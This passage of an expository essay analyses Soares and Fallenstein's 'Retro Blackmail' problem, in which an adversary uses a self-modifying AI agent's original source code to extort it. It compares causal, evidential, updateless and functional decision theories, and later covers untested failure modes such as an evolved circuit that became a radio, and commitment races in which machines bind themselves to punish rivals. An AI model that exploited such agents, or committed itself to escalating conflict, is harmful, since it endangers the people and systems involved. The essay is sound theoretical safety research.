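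A researcher who runs an exact copy of the agent's code on the same inputs avoids most of this difficulty, since both runs use the same notation. But he may predict the agent some other way. MacAskill's example is a predictor who expects Scots to take one box and the English to take two. A blackmailer might threaten every program from a certain firm because most of the firm's programs pay. If he would threaten this one regardless of its own code, the patch can't deter him and costs an extra $50 million when he makes the threat. Facing this blackmailer, an agent that respects logical dependence would decline the patch, just as a causal agent would.

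Many cases fall between these two. For instance, the blackmailer might study the firm's design manual or test a similar program. MacAskill finds it implausible that a small change in how a prediction is made should suddenly change what is rational. A theory that allowed degrees of dependence could avoid this jump, because the agent would switch choices at the point where both options were worth the same. But measuring those degrees requires an account of logically impossible suppositions, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has one.

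### If the researcher cannot foresee the agent's decision theory

A commenter on the notes on Carlsmith's essay raises a related objection. Omicron, the predictor in those notes, can work out what any given decision theory recommends. But if she can't predict or observe which theory a person will settle on, she gives an undecided person no incentive to become a one-boxer, because she will fill the boxes the same way whichever theory they choose.

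For Retro Blackmail, this means the researcher might know that patched agents refuse to pay and unpatched agents pay, but be unable to tell which kind this agent will become. If he releases the virus with the same probability v in either case, the patch costs the agent 50v on average, and the agent should decline it under both the causal and the logical calculation.

He may also be able to foresee the choice only some of the time. Let k be the probability that his simulation shows correctly whether the agent will adopt the patch. Otherwise he assumes that it will pay, as most agents do. In millions of dollars, the logical calculation gives:

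- Adopting the patch: −150(1 − k)
- Declining the patch: −100

Adopting the patch is better if k is above one third. A causal agent would accept the patch at the same threshold if k were the chance that the researcher would inspect its current program. But it gives no weight to the chance that he will predict from the old code what that inspection would show.

The objection applies best to people, whose choice of decision theory may depend on their temperament and on which argument they heard last. It could also apply to a program whose response to the patch depends on something it learned after the theft. But Soares and Fallenstein's agent decides whether to accept the patch by applying the causal formula to facts the researcher already has, so he can foresee which kind of agent it will become.

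### Is it cheating to read the old code?

After Soares published his talk, a reader asked whether simulating an earlier stage of the agent was cheating. The reader had in mind Yudkowsky's distinction between problems that reward what an agent decides and problems that reward the kind of algorithm it uses to decide. For example, a billionaire might pay only programs that choose an option because it comes first in the alphabet. A program that weighs the consequences would then get nothing, even if it picked the same option.

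Soares replied that this second kind of problem was a separate issue and that his institute hadn't entirely excluded it from its research. He added that the adversary leaves the agent free to change.

One way to test whether Retro Blackmail is fair is to replace the original program with another that makes the same choices for different reasons. Suppose the replacement has no decision theory, only a line of code that makes it adopt any patch it is offered. The researcher will see it adopt the patch and won't blackmail it. If another program declines the patch because of an unfounded belief about patches, he will blackmail it just as he would a causal agent. Retro Blackmail passes the test because the researcher's response depends only on what the program would do.

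The test would be unfair if the researcher took a shortcut and threatened every program that contained the causal formula, including those with a special rule against paying ransoms. It would also be unfair if he ignored changes that the original program had no part in. Suppose the programmers replace the agent's decision procedure at 7:00 with one that takes logical dependence into account, and he simulates the 6:00 version as if they had left it alone. He then penalizes the new procedure for what a different procedure would have done. The patch won't keep him away, and refusing it is the better choice under both the causal and the logical calculation.

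Yudkowsky and Soares claim that functional decision theory does at least as well as its rivals in all "fair" problems, meaning those in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the problem at hand. MacAskill objects that this class has no precise definition. Schwarz thinks theorists will disagree about which problems are fair because they read "depends" differently. Evidential theorists will read it as evidential dependence, while causal theorists will say that even Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the payoff depends partly on what is already in the box.

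Replacing the program avoids this dispute, since it only requires comparing how the researcher treats different programs. But it proves less, because it shows only that he isn't punishing the agent for its theory. A causal theorist can still say that the researcher responds to choices the present agent cannot affect.

### An adversary who punishes refusers

Schwarz's *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* describes a variant with the same boxes, called Newcomb's Revenge. The demon puts the million in the opaque box only if she predicts that the player would take two boxes in Newcomb's original problem. Everyone takes both boxes in the new game. Those who would take one box in the original get $1,000, and those who would take two get $1,001,000. Schwarz sees no reason to call this demon less fair than the original one, who rewards the opposite disposition.

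A similar mirror can be built for Retro Blackmail. A saboteur has the agent's original source code and the same virus. He simulates how the program would respond to the researcher's blackmail, and releases the virus if it adopts the patch. He never asks for money. If both adversaries predict perfectly, the agent's payoffs in millions are:

| | Agent meets the researcher | Agent meets the saboteur |
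|---|---|---|
| **Program that adopts the patch** | 0 | −150 |
| **Program that declines the patch** | −100 | 0 |

The saboteur treats programs alike if they give the same responses, so he passes the replacement test too. Yudkowsky and Soares's definition excludes him because he punishes the agent for how it would act in a different problem. This difference between the two adversaries is real, but it may not help an agent that could meet either. For that agent, the two encounters are parts of one larger problem, and its response to the patch affects both outcomes.

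If a program meets the researcher with probability p and the saboteur with probability m, it does better by adopting the patch when 100p is greater than 150m, which means the researcher must be more than 1.5 times as likely as the saboteur. No decision theory can determine how likely each of them is.

There is some reason to expect more researchers than saboteurs, since each successful attack earns the researcher $100 million. The saboteur gains nothing and loses $150 million each time he releases the virus, if it costs him what it costs the researcher. A commenter on Schwarz's post similarly argues that people constantly judge character to decide whom to trust, while demons who punish trustworthiness are rare. Schwarz replied that this may depend on treating people as if they cared only about money or years in prison. Real people also care about integrity, their reputation and one another,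 so fewer of their dealings may resemble Newcomb's problem.

The saboteur could still have a motive. A gang that blackmailed many programs might attack those that refuse, to discourage programmers from writing more of them. That would be worthwhile only if enough programmers responded by writing programs that pay.

### Does being exploitable make an agent irrational?

The saboteur case shows that losing money to an adversary isn't enough to make an agent irrational. For any decision theory, someone could set up a problem that rewards agents for following a different one. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge this and instead look for cases in which an agent voluntarily loses money when it could have walked away and lost nothing.

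In their example, a seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and a buyer may take one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer wouldn't buy. Her predictions are 75% accurate. If he buys a box, it contains money only 25% of the time, so she pays out $0.75 and gains $0.25 on average.

A causal buyer regards the contents as fixed. The seller has filled at least one box, because she can't have predicted that he would buy both. His probabilities for money in the two boxes must therefore add up to at least 1, so one of them must be at least one half. By the causal formula, buying that box has an expected value of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so he buys it. As soon as he pays, he learns from his own choice that the box is probably empty and agrees with the seller that it was a bad purchase.

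The seller can profit with much less accuracy. If she predicts correctly 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the box she expects him to leave. He still values one of the boxes at $1.05 or more, but the one he buys pays out only 0.45 × $2.10 on average, or about $0.95. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that people are often this predictable. By October 2020, an online rock-paper-scissors program had won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds.

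A buyer would do better if he could toss a coin whose result the seller couldn't predict. But the causal formula never makes him strictly prefer tossing it, and the seller could empty both boxes if she saw him do so.

The buyer has less of an excuse than the agent in Retro Blackmail. He could refuse both boxes and lose nothing, whatever the seller had predicted. The blackmailed agent would lose money with either option if the virus was coming, so the two calculations disagree about whether it could have avoided the loss. The agent can also adopt the patch and still follow the causal formula if it is certain that the simulated original will adopt it, while no beliefs about the boxes would lead an orthodox causal buyer to refuse both.

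Oesterheld and Conitzer turn the average loss into a certain one by adding an earlier step. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. The buyer knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday and expects to lose $0.25 on it, so he pays the fee. He loses $0.20 for certain, although he could have lost nothing by refusing both offers.

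Self-modification would stop the seller from exploiting the buyer if he changed himself before she examined his program. He would compare becoming someone who buys, which loses $0.25 on average, with becoming someone who never buys, which loses nothing. The causal formula would favour never buying, because the edit would influence her prediction.

An edit on Monday would come too late for this, because the buyer would treat Sunday's prediction as fixed, value one of the boxes at $0.50 or more and commit himself to buying it. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a modified causal theory in which the agent follows on Tuesday the plan it would have chosen on Monday. Such an agent saves the $0.20 fee but still loses money on average if it buys a box.

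If the seller predicts from the buyer's original source code, no edit can come early enough to affect the prediction. The causal successor would buy a box from her for the same reason it declines the patch, and would lose $0.25 on average each time. The seller and the blackmailer both profit from predictions that the successor believes it can't influence.

A causal theorist could say that someone who walks away usually leaves money behind, because the seller fills both boxes when she expects no purchase. The same defence is used in Newcomb's problem, but here it supports a purchase that the buyer expects to regret. The seller case is therefore better evidence against the causal formula as an account of rational choice, while Retro Blackmail is better evidence that a causal agent won't repair itself. The agent in Retro Blackmail sees no benefit in the patch as long as the researcher predicts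 its behaviour only from the original source code.

One remedy Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest would protect the buyer but not the blackmailed agent. The buyer could consider several probability distributions and judge each option by the one that makes it look worst. Each box then looks probably empty, so he buys neither, though he would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. By the same rule, adopting the patch could cost the blackmailed agent $150 million and declining it at most $100 million, so the agent would decline the patch and still pay the blackmailer.

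## Which decision procedures resist the attack?

The agent in Retro Blackmail keeps its money only if the researcher can foresee from its original source code that it will refuse to pay. It might refuse because it adopted the patch, or because its decision procedure leads it to refuse when the demand arrives. The table shows how many millions of dollars an agent loses under each of six procedures, if its programmers wrote the procedure into its original source code and the researcher predicts perfectly. In the Counterfactual Blackmail column, the agent has had no opportunity to modify itself.

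| Original procedure | Counterfactual Blackmail | Retro Blackmail, patch offered | Retro Blackmail, no patch offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Causal, choosing whole policies | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Causal, acting on the earliest useful precommitment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Evidential | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Updateless | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Functional | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Choosing policies by their causal effects

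A causal agent pays when it is blackmailed, but if asked to design a program that might face ordinary blackmail, it would design one that refuses to pay. Soares and Fallenstein remove this mismatch with policy selection, in which the agent chooses a whole policy and then takes the action that policy assigns to what it observes.

In Counterfactual Blackmail, the agent compares a policy of paying with a policy of refusing as if it had not yet seen any virus. The researcher steals a program that already contains this choice, so the choice influences what he finds. Paying loses 100 and refusing loses nothing, so the agent refuses. Choosing a policy doesn't limit the agent, because a policy can specify a response to every observation. An agent that selects policies can therefore always imitate one that decides act by act, but the reverse isn't true.

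In Retro Blackmail, the researcher simulates the agent's code as it stood before the agent chose a policy, so that choice has no causal effect on the simulation. The agent therefore judges paying to be the better policy, as the causal successor does, and pays. Policy selection stops the agent from revising its plan when bad news arrives, but the agent still ranks plans by their causal effects alone.

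An agent can't choose a policy before it exists, so its choice can't come before the writing of its original source code. If the causal graph did place the choice there, the choice would affect both the simulation and the real agent, and refusing would be the better policy.

### Acting on the earliest useful precommitment

In an online discussion with Soares, a reader proposed that the agent act as if it had chosen earlier, doing whatever a causal agent would have bound itself to do if it could have made a free precommitment before the universe began. Such a precommitment would have shaped the original source code, so the researcher would have found a program that refuses to pay. An agent built to follow this rule therefore refuses and loses nothing.

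A causal agent would not adopt the rule on its own, for the same reason that it declines the patch. If an agent starts out causal and somehow comes to follow the rule later, the rule gives the right answer only if the researcher can foresee the change. The reader overlooked this condition. If the programmers secretly install the rule at 7:00, the researcher still expects payment and releases the virus. The agent then refuses to pay, as if it had precommitted long ago, and loses $150 million. It would have done better to pay, because its new procedure had not influenced the prediction.

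*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a forum post, describes a related idea as "cooperating with your past self". In Retro Blackmail, the agent's actual past self doesn't help if it reasoned causally. Its original source code already existed even at its first moment, so it would have wanted its later self to pay this blackmailer. The reader's rule works only because it relies on an imagined earlier self.

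Soares objected that the rule misses some logical connections. He imagined two alien species, too far apart to exchange signals, that build machines almost as soon as the universe begins. The machines spread outward, meet in the middle and have to play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Under the rule, both machines defect, because neither could have influenced the other by committing to cooperate, however early it did so.

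The reader thought defecting was correct. Soares then asked what the machines should do if they inspected each other's source code and found that it was identical by coincidence. The reader agreed that they should cooperate. The rule doesn't account for this, because no earlier event made the programs match. It succeeds in Retro Blackmail because someone wrote the source code that both the agent and the simulation run, and that earlier event made them match.

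### Evidential agents

An evidential agent would cooperate with its accidental double, since its own act is strong evidence of what the double will do. It treats the researcher's simulation the same way. It adopts the patch because the simulated original has then almost certainly adopted it too, so the agent expects to lose nothing, whereas it expects to lose 100 if it declines. Even if the researcher sometimes makes mistakes, the agent adopts the patch as long as he is right more than 60% of the time, because it accepts the comparison of average losses that a causal agent rejects.

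The evidential agent does worse if nobody offers it the patch before the demand arrives. Once it has seen the virus, paying or refusing gives it no further evidence about whether the virus exists. Paying costs 100 and refusing costs 150, so it pays. The researcher can predict this from the original source code, so he releases the virus.

Soares and Fallenstein assert in a single sentence that evidential decision theory "suffers from similar instability under self-modification, for similar reasons". Retro Blackmail doesn't support this when the patch is on offer, because the evidential agent accepts the change that the causal agent resists. The theories are similar in that both lead an agent to rank the same policies differently at different times. A causal agent's ranking changes when events pass beyond its influence, and an evidential agent's changes when it learns something.

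This gives the two agents different successors. Suppose an evidential agent edits itself at 7:00 so that it will always follow the policy that looks best at that moment. It will then refuse any blackmailer it had not heard from by 7:00, even one who has its original source code, as long as he can foresee the edit. But if it saw a virus at 6:55, it will still pay the blackmailer behind it. An adversary who wants to exploit an evidential agent should therefore show it the virus before it can first edit itself.

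An evidential agent may also pay to remain ignorant. Yudkowsky and Soares note that it would buy a blindfold before playing Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, because it would take both boxes if it saw the money. In Retro Blackmail, the equivalent would be a filter that deletes every blackmail message unread, so the agent can never pay. An evidential agent would pay up to $100 million for this filter, since it expects the simulated original to buy one too. A causal agent would pay to avoid the filter, just as it would pay to avoid the patch.

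The evidential agent's decision about the patch also depends on what it believes about itself. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that would take the best available act only if cosmic rays struck its hardware. Taking the best act would then be evidence of damage, which can make a worse act look better. Suppose an agent thinks that if it adopts the patch, the probability that a hardware fault caused the choice is h. The researcher's computer wouldn't have that fault, so the simulated original would decline, the virus would come, and the patched agent would lose 150. Adopting is then worth −150h and declining −100, so the agent declines if h is above two thirds.

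An agent that is certain it will decline the patch can't compare accepting it with declining it, because a probability conditional on an impossible event is undefined. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that sufficiently extreme beliefs can lead an evidential agent to do anything. They interpret two refinements of evidential decision theory, Richard Jeffrey's ratification and Ellery Eells's defence based on self-knowledge, as ways of giving the agent such beliefs, which lead it to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. An evidential agent refined in this way would probably also decline the patch.

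### Updateless decision theory

Updateless decision theory combines policy selection with logical counterfactuals, which are suppositions about what would follow if an algorithm gave a different output. An evidential agent gives in once it has seen the virus, but policy selection prevents this. Logical counterfactuals also stop the agent from treating the simulation as independent of its own choice, which is how a causal agent treats it.

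In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm S that receives an input X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. If S returns Y, every program that runs S on X receives Y. The choice also affects programs that never run S but run something logically related to it, such as a differently written algorithm that always gives the same output.

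Dai treats the physical world as one large program that runs S in various places. The agent looks for those places and chooses the output that makes the whole program turn out best. Retro Blackmail without the patch can be written as a program of this kind:

```
if S("demand") == "pay":        # the researcher's simulation
    if S("demand") == "pay":    # the real agent
        return -100
    else:
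        return -150
else:
    return 0
```

Both calls to S have the same input, so they return the same answer, and the line that returns −150 never runs. The program returns −100 if S returns "pay" and 0 if S returns "refuse", so the agent refuses. A causal agent would hold the first call fixed and vary only the second, which makes paying look better whenever the first call might return "pay".

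An agent usually can't be certain what follows from its output. Dai therefore assumes that the agent has a "mathematical intuition subroutine", which estimates how likely each course of events is for each possible output. The agent then chooses the output with the highest expected utility. It doesn't explicitly update on its input. When it receives the demand, it doesn't rule out the course of events in which nobody makes a demand, because its answer helps determine whether the demand is made.

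This first version chooses an output only for the input it has received. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a formula for a later version, which evaluates every mapping f from inputs to outputs:

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

E is a possible course of events, and M(f, E) is its probability if the agent implements the mapping f. The agent finds the best mapping, then looks up the output for the input it received.

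Choosing a mapping from inputs to actions helps when copies of the agent receive different inputs. Suppose one copy sees the number 1, the other sees 2, and they win a prize only if they press different buttons. A copy that considers only its own number has no reason to prefer either button. If both choose a mapping, they can settle on "left for 1, right for 2", provided they break ties in the same way. In Retro Blackmail, both versions of the procedure refuse, because the simulated agent sees the same demand as the real one would.

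### Searching for proofs

Soares and Fallenstein describe a version of updateless decision theory that uses formal proof instead of mathematical intuition. The agent is an algorithm, A(), and the environment is an algorithm, E(), that computes the outcome. The procedure goes through the outcomes from best to worst, checking the available policies for each one. It returns the first policy for which the standard axioms of arithmetic prove "if A() outputs this policy, then E() outputs this outcome".

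In Retro Blackmail the outcomes are 0, −100 and −150, and the policies are Pay and Refuse. The search runs as follows:

1. It looks for a proof that Pay leads to 0. An agent that pays gets blackmailed, so there is no such proof.
2. It looks for a proof that Refuse leads to 0. If A() outputs Refuse, so does the instance of A() that the researcher examines, and he doesn't release the virus. This can be proved, so the procedure returns Refuse.

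The procedure never gets as far as −100 or −150.

For simplicity, Soares and Fallenstein don't let the agent modify itself after the theft, so their example doesn't show what an updateless agent would do if someone offered it the patch. The example is easy to extend, though. If each policy also specified whether to adopt the patch, every policy that included refusing the demand would provably lead to 0. The procedure would return whichever of these policies it reached first, so the agent would refuse the demand and wouldn't need the patch to do so.

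No computer could carry out this search in general, because the procedure has to know whether a proof of any length exists. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want to define the best policy, and a definition needn't be a practical program.

A more serious limitation is that the procedure works only if it can prove that a policy leads to a particular outcome. If the researcher makes a random mistake 1% of the time, neither policy is certain to lead to any one outcome on the list. The procedure then finds no proof and returns the policy that comes first alphabetically, which here is Pay. To avoid this, it would have to compare expected utilities.

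### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares express functional decision theory with the same "do" operation that Pearl uses for causal graphs. In simplified notation, an agent with observation x chooses the act a that maximizes:

- Causal: E[U | do(act = a), x]
- Functional: E[U | do(F(x) = a)]

F is the agent's decision function, and F(x) is its output on the observation x. The causal agent intervenes on its physical act, which affects only events downstream of that act, while the functional agent intervenes on F(x), which affects everything that depends on that output.

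When someone offers a functional agent the patch, the output F(offer) determines both the agent's response and the simulated original's. Either both adopt the patch or both decline it, so the agent adopts it. Even if the researcher reasons about the program without running it, his reasoning contains a representation of F. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to having a "twin" in the predictor's mind.

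Schwarz's description of the theory shows how unusual this supposition is. A causal agent considers what would happen if it chose A or B, whereas a functional agent considers what would happen if functional decision theory recommended A or B.

If nobody offers the patch, the agent has to respond directly to the demand, so it intervenes on F(demand). Setting this output to "refuse" makes the simulated agent refuse too, and the researcher then has no reason to release the virus. The agent therefore refuses, even though it can see that he has released it. The agent uses the observation to identify which output to set, but doesn't hold the virus's release fixed when it works out the consequences.

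*Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, another forum post, argues that refusing at this point makes sense only under some unusual view of reality. On one such view, other branches of reality exist, and the agent's refusal prevents blackmail there. On another, refusing makes the situation in which the agent was blackmailed impossible. On a third, the agent is the abstract computation that determines whether blackmail occurs, not the physical machine that received the demand.

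Retro Blackmail is a counterexample to the post's claim that functional decision theory departs from ordinary reasoning only when an agent has had no time to bind itself. A causal agent in this problem has time to bind itself and still declines the patch. The case for the patch also requires fewer metaphysical assumptions than the case for refusing to pay after the virus is out. At step 2 the agent doesn't know whether the virus is coming, so it doesn't have to suppose that anything it has observed is false.

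Updateless and functional decision theory give the same answers here. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of functional decision theory that also selects whole policies. In a comment on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, Dai writes that he knows of no strong argument for preferring the functional theory to the updateless one.

### Logical counterfactuals

Both theories require the agent to work out what would follow if its algorithm gave an output that it doesn't actually give. Yudkowsky and Soares would like an operator that takes any logical sentence and describes how things would be if that sentence were true, but they don't know how to define one, so they assume the agent already has a graph showing how a change in its output would affect everything else. They call inferring such a graph from observation and experiment "perhaps the largest open problem" for their theory.

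To draw the graph for Retro Blackmail, the agent has to recognise that the researcher's simulation runs the same algorithm as it does. This is easy if he runs an exact copy, but harder if he has translated the program into another language or disguised it, since the agent then has to identify the algorithm from the physical process that carries it out. Proof search doesn't need a graph, because a proof about the environment can establish that two programs always give the same output, though finding that proof may be just as hard.

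Programs that are similar but not equivalent raise a further problem. Soares and Fallenstein consider an opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma who does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. The graph for this game is simple, because the opponent's move depends only on the agent's algorithm and a random variable.

An actual blackmailer might have only a rough model or an early prototype of the agent. The model's past behaviour would show how often it had agreed with the agent, but some of that agreement might have nothing to do with how either of them decides. The agent needs to know how the model's output would change if the agent's own output changed. The reader who proposed the earliest precommitment asked whether anyone had worked out how to weigh such connections, and Soares replied that nobody had. The reader suspected that the connections between any two people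 alive today were negligible.

An agent has less reason to adopt the patch when the connection is weaker. *When to take one box, when to take two* suggests that functional decision theory may even recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem if the predictor merely sorts people into categories. Such a predictor has no model of the player's decision function that would change with the player's choice.

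Proof search has a separate problem, because in standard logic a false statement implies everything. Suppose A() is a trivial program that always outputs Refuse. The axioms of arithmetic prove that A() doesn't output Pay, so they also prove every statement of the form "if A() outputs Pay, then...", including "if A() outputs Pay, then E() outputs 0". A search for this program's best policy may find that worthless proof first and recommend paying. Soares and Fallenstein wonder whether such a simple program, or a rock with a word written on it, should count as an agent.

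The search avoids this mistake when the program it evaluates is itself. Suppose there were a proof that it never outputs Pay. There would then be a proof that Pay leads to 0, and the search would find this second proof and output Pay, contradicting the first. So if arithmetic is consistent, there is no proof that the search never outputs Pay. Soares and Fallenstein credit this argument to Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. The argument rules out the mistake in the agent's reasoning about its own options, but it doesn't provide a general account of what would happen if some other program did what it provably never does.

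Yudkowsky and Soares find that an agent can't avoid impossible suppositions by asking what would happen if it used a different decision function. The predictor predicts the function that the agent actually uses. To reach the right answer, the agent would have to imagine that this function had behaved like the substitute, which is the supposition it was trying to avoid.

Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical. Mathematicians can discuss what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though it may be necessarily true. An agent also only needs to answer narrow questions, such as how a particular prediction would change if the agent's output were different. Soares and Fallenstein are less confident and allow that there may be no satisfactory method. They add that causal decision theory isn't fully specified either, since it treats the agent's act as a single node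 in a graph when the act arises from many physical parts.

### Recent work

Some recent research avoids logical counterfactuals by building the dependence directly into the agent's model of the world. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests agents that consider a set of probability distributions and prepare for the worst of them. In one test, they play Newcomb's problem against a predictor who reads their policy. If an agent takes one box with probability p and the predictor's accuracy is α, she predicts one-boxing with probability

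p(2α − 1) + (1 − α).

A predictor with an accuracy (α) of 0.5 is guessing, while a perfect predictor predicts one-boxing exactly as often as the agent does it. With the payoffs in this test, one-boxing is best if α is above 0.55, and the agents learn to one-box when the predictor is accurate enough.

The same formula can be applied to Retro Blackmail. Let p be the probability that the agent will pay, and suppose the researcher releases the virus whenever he predicts payment. The agent's expected loss in millions is then

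[p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)] × (150 − 50p).

For an agent that always pays or always refuses, this gives the same losses as the earlier calculation for the patch, so refusing is better whenever α is above 0.6. Randomising never beats the better of these two policies. An agent with this model would therefore resist the attack. But whoever builds the model must first assume that a prediction from the original source code is a function of the agent's present policy, and a causal agent would reject that assumption.

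In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) uses only causal counterfactuals but adds a variable for the decision theory an agent follows. In his model of Newcomb's problem, this variable influences the prediction. He evaluates a theory by asking how a whole population would fare if someone made everyone follow it, for example through education. The analogous question in Retro Blackmail is which procedure the programmers should write into the original source code, and by that measure a procedure that refuses to pay does better than one that pays.

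Sjölander also proposes a new rule, personal decision theory, under which each agent maximizes its own estimate of how well it would do if something outside it set its act. Setting the act doesn't change the agent's decision theory, so it doesn't change the prediction either. An agent following this rule would apparently decline the patch, even though Sjölander's population test favours programs that adopt it.

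In the same comment, Dai describes progress on these questions as "significantly stalled". He notes that the early versions of updateless decision theory still update on logical facts, and that a later version fixed this in an unsatisfying way. The difficulty appears if one replaces the coin in counterfactual mugging with a distant digit of π, so that Omega asks for money if the digit is even. With a coin, Omega can find out how the agent would respond to the other result by showing that result to a simulated copy. But if the digit is odd, a copy told that it is even might calculate it and find that it is odd. To prevent this, Omega would have to tamper with the copy's arithmetic, and nobody has a principled way to decide which parts of the calculation to change.

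## Should a self-modifying agent be updateless from the start?

Although updateless decision theory is unfinished, Soares and Fallenstein think programmers need something like it before they build a very capable machine. They argue that programmers can't leave the choice of decision theory to the system itself, because a system that starts out causal won't repair its weakness to Retro Blackmail, however intelligent it becomes.

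### The argument against delegation

A causal system judges every change to itself by the causal formula, so it will correct many of its faults but keep this one, even if it has the right goals. The agent in Retro Blackmail wants to keep its money, as its owners presumably do, but it loses $100 million because of how it works out what would happen if it acted differently. Programmers have to get that reasoning right as well as the goals.

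Tests may not reveal the fault either. Soares and Fallenstein cite a genetic algorithm, described by Bird and Layzell in 2002, that improved circuit designs by varying and selecting them. In a simulation it would have evolved an oscillating circuit, but on real hardware it turned the tracks of its circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A highly capable system may likewise meet situations its testers never imagined. For example, a causal trading program could pass years of tests if none of them involved blackmail using its original source code.

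The argument's weakest premise is that the system will follow the causal formula closely. No real program could follow it exactly, since that would require knowing everything about the world and evaluating every possible act. Soares and Fallenstein use the ideal causal agent to show what practical programs would be approximating. A rough approximation might still accept the patch by luck, or because its programmers had added a rule against paying ransoms. The argument also counts only against starting with a causal agent, so the case for starting with an updateless one has to rest on how updateless agents perform.

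Soares and Fallenstein also consider what to do if nobody works out a satisfactory decision theory in time. Programmers could use an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and instruct the system to work out which decision theory people would have wanted if they had had longer to think, and then adopt it. This could protect the system from Retro Blackmail, because the instruction would be in its original source code. If the researcher could foresee that people would choose a theory that refuses to pay, he would leave the system alone.

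This fallback requires programmers to first trust the system to make that one decision well. Soares and Fallenstein aren't sure that present knowledge of decision theory is enough even for this. If the system used the causal formula in the meantime, its programmers would still have to specify which part of the machine counts as its act, which policies it can choose from and what counts as an observation. They would also have to allow for physical side effects, such as the machine overheating because a choice takes too much computation. Someone might also blackmail the system before it had finished its investigation.

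### A number game that the better predictor loses

An updateless agent does badly in a game that Vladimir Slepnev described in 2011, because it predicts its opponent so well. Soares and Fallenstein present it as a game between a human and an agent that can fully simulate the human. Each player writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets their own number in dollars. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

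The human doesn't know exactly how the agent works, but he has heard that it is a very powerful predictor. He reasons that if he writes 9, it will foresee this and write 1, because $1 is better than nothing. He is right, and he gets $9. (Writing 10 would be riskier, because the agent would then get nothing whatever it wrote and would have no reason to let him win.)

If the human had faced an opponent who couldn't predict his number, he would have had no reason to expect the opponent to write 1. He might well have written 5, and the opponent could have had $5 too. Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that greater predictive power can harm an agent this way. They compare the human's position to a "first mover advantage".

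Being updateless helps an agent when others predict it and adapt to its policy. In the number game, the agent predicts the human and adapts, so the human benefits instead. The agent is in the same position as the researcher in Retro Blackmail, who predicts his opponent and chooses his best response, so a program can keep him away by refusing to pay.

The agent could instead insist on 5, whatever number it foresees. Suppose the human has probability d of being able to tell in advance how the agent will respond, and that he writes 5 if he can tell it will insist and 9 otherwise. Insisting is then worth an average of 5d dollars to the agent, while adapting is worth $1, so insisting is better if d is above one fifth.

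The human has only heard about the agent's powers, which suggests that d is small and that $1 may be the best the agent can get. But he also reasons correctly about how such an agent will respond, so his number may depend logically on its procedure. To choose well, the agent needs to measure this dependence, and nobody has a satisfactory way to do that.

The game is evidence against the hope that an updateless agent will come out ahead in every encounter where one side predicts the other. It doesn't favour causal decision theory, though, since a causal agent that could simulate the human would also write 1.

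### Commitment races

If both players can bind themselves, each may want to do so first. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care whether their present options result from someone's past malice. He calls them both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone who is likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and they give in to credible threats unless doing so would hurt their reputation too much.

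His main illustration is Chicken, a game in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away his steering wheel forces the other to swerve. If both do this at the same moment, they crash.

Who commits first, in Kokotajlo's sense, depends on what each agent knows when it commits, not on clock time. An agent that learns of the other's commitment before making its own is at a disadvantage, because it will adapt to that commitment. More thought can therefore hurt an agent, as it does in the number game, which pressures agents to commit before they understand their situation. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once, so agents have a strong incentive to do it early.

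The danger is that two agents will make incompatible commitments. *The Commitment Races problem* describes two machines that think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Both solutions are standard proposals for a fair division. When the machines meet years later, their commitments force them into all-out war.

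Kokotajlo gives no figures, but a simple example shows how the two standards can conflict. Suppose machines A and B can share a project's profits but get nothing if they don't agree. B can have $10 million as long as A takes no more than $5 million. Above that, each extra million for A costs B two million, so A could get $10 million only if B got nothing.

The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two gains. It gives A $5 million and B $10 million, for a product of 50. If A took $6 million, B would get $8 million, and the product would fall to 48. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each machine the same fraction of the most it could have had, in this case two thirds of $10 million, or about $6.7 million each. If A has bound itself to Kalai–Smorodinsky and B to Nash, A insists on $6.7 million and B on $10 million, and no division of the profits satisfies both.

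Kokotajlo argues that even a capable machine that sees this coming may not choose a better commitment, because agents would benefit collectively from learning more first, but each benefits individually from committing earlier. He accepts that costly fights are fairly rare among people today. But programs may differ because they can make a drastic commitment by editing their code and can more easily prove they have done so. Some may also be hard to retaliate against. He isn't certain the problem is serious. When he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he was later glad that he had been unable to bind himself to anything.

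*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a forum post from April 2025, was more optimistic about artificial superintelligence (ASI). It proposed that a machine could resist a rival's influence by making its own commitment before simulating the rival. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thought the proposal might stop a small overlap between two demands from leading to disaster.

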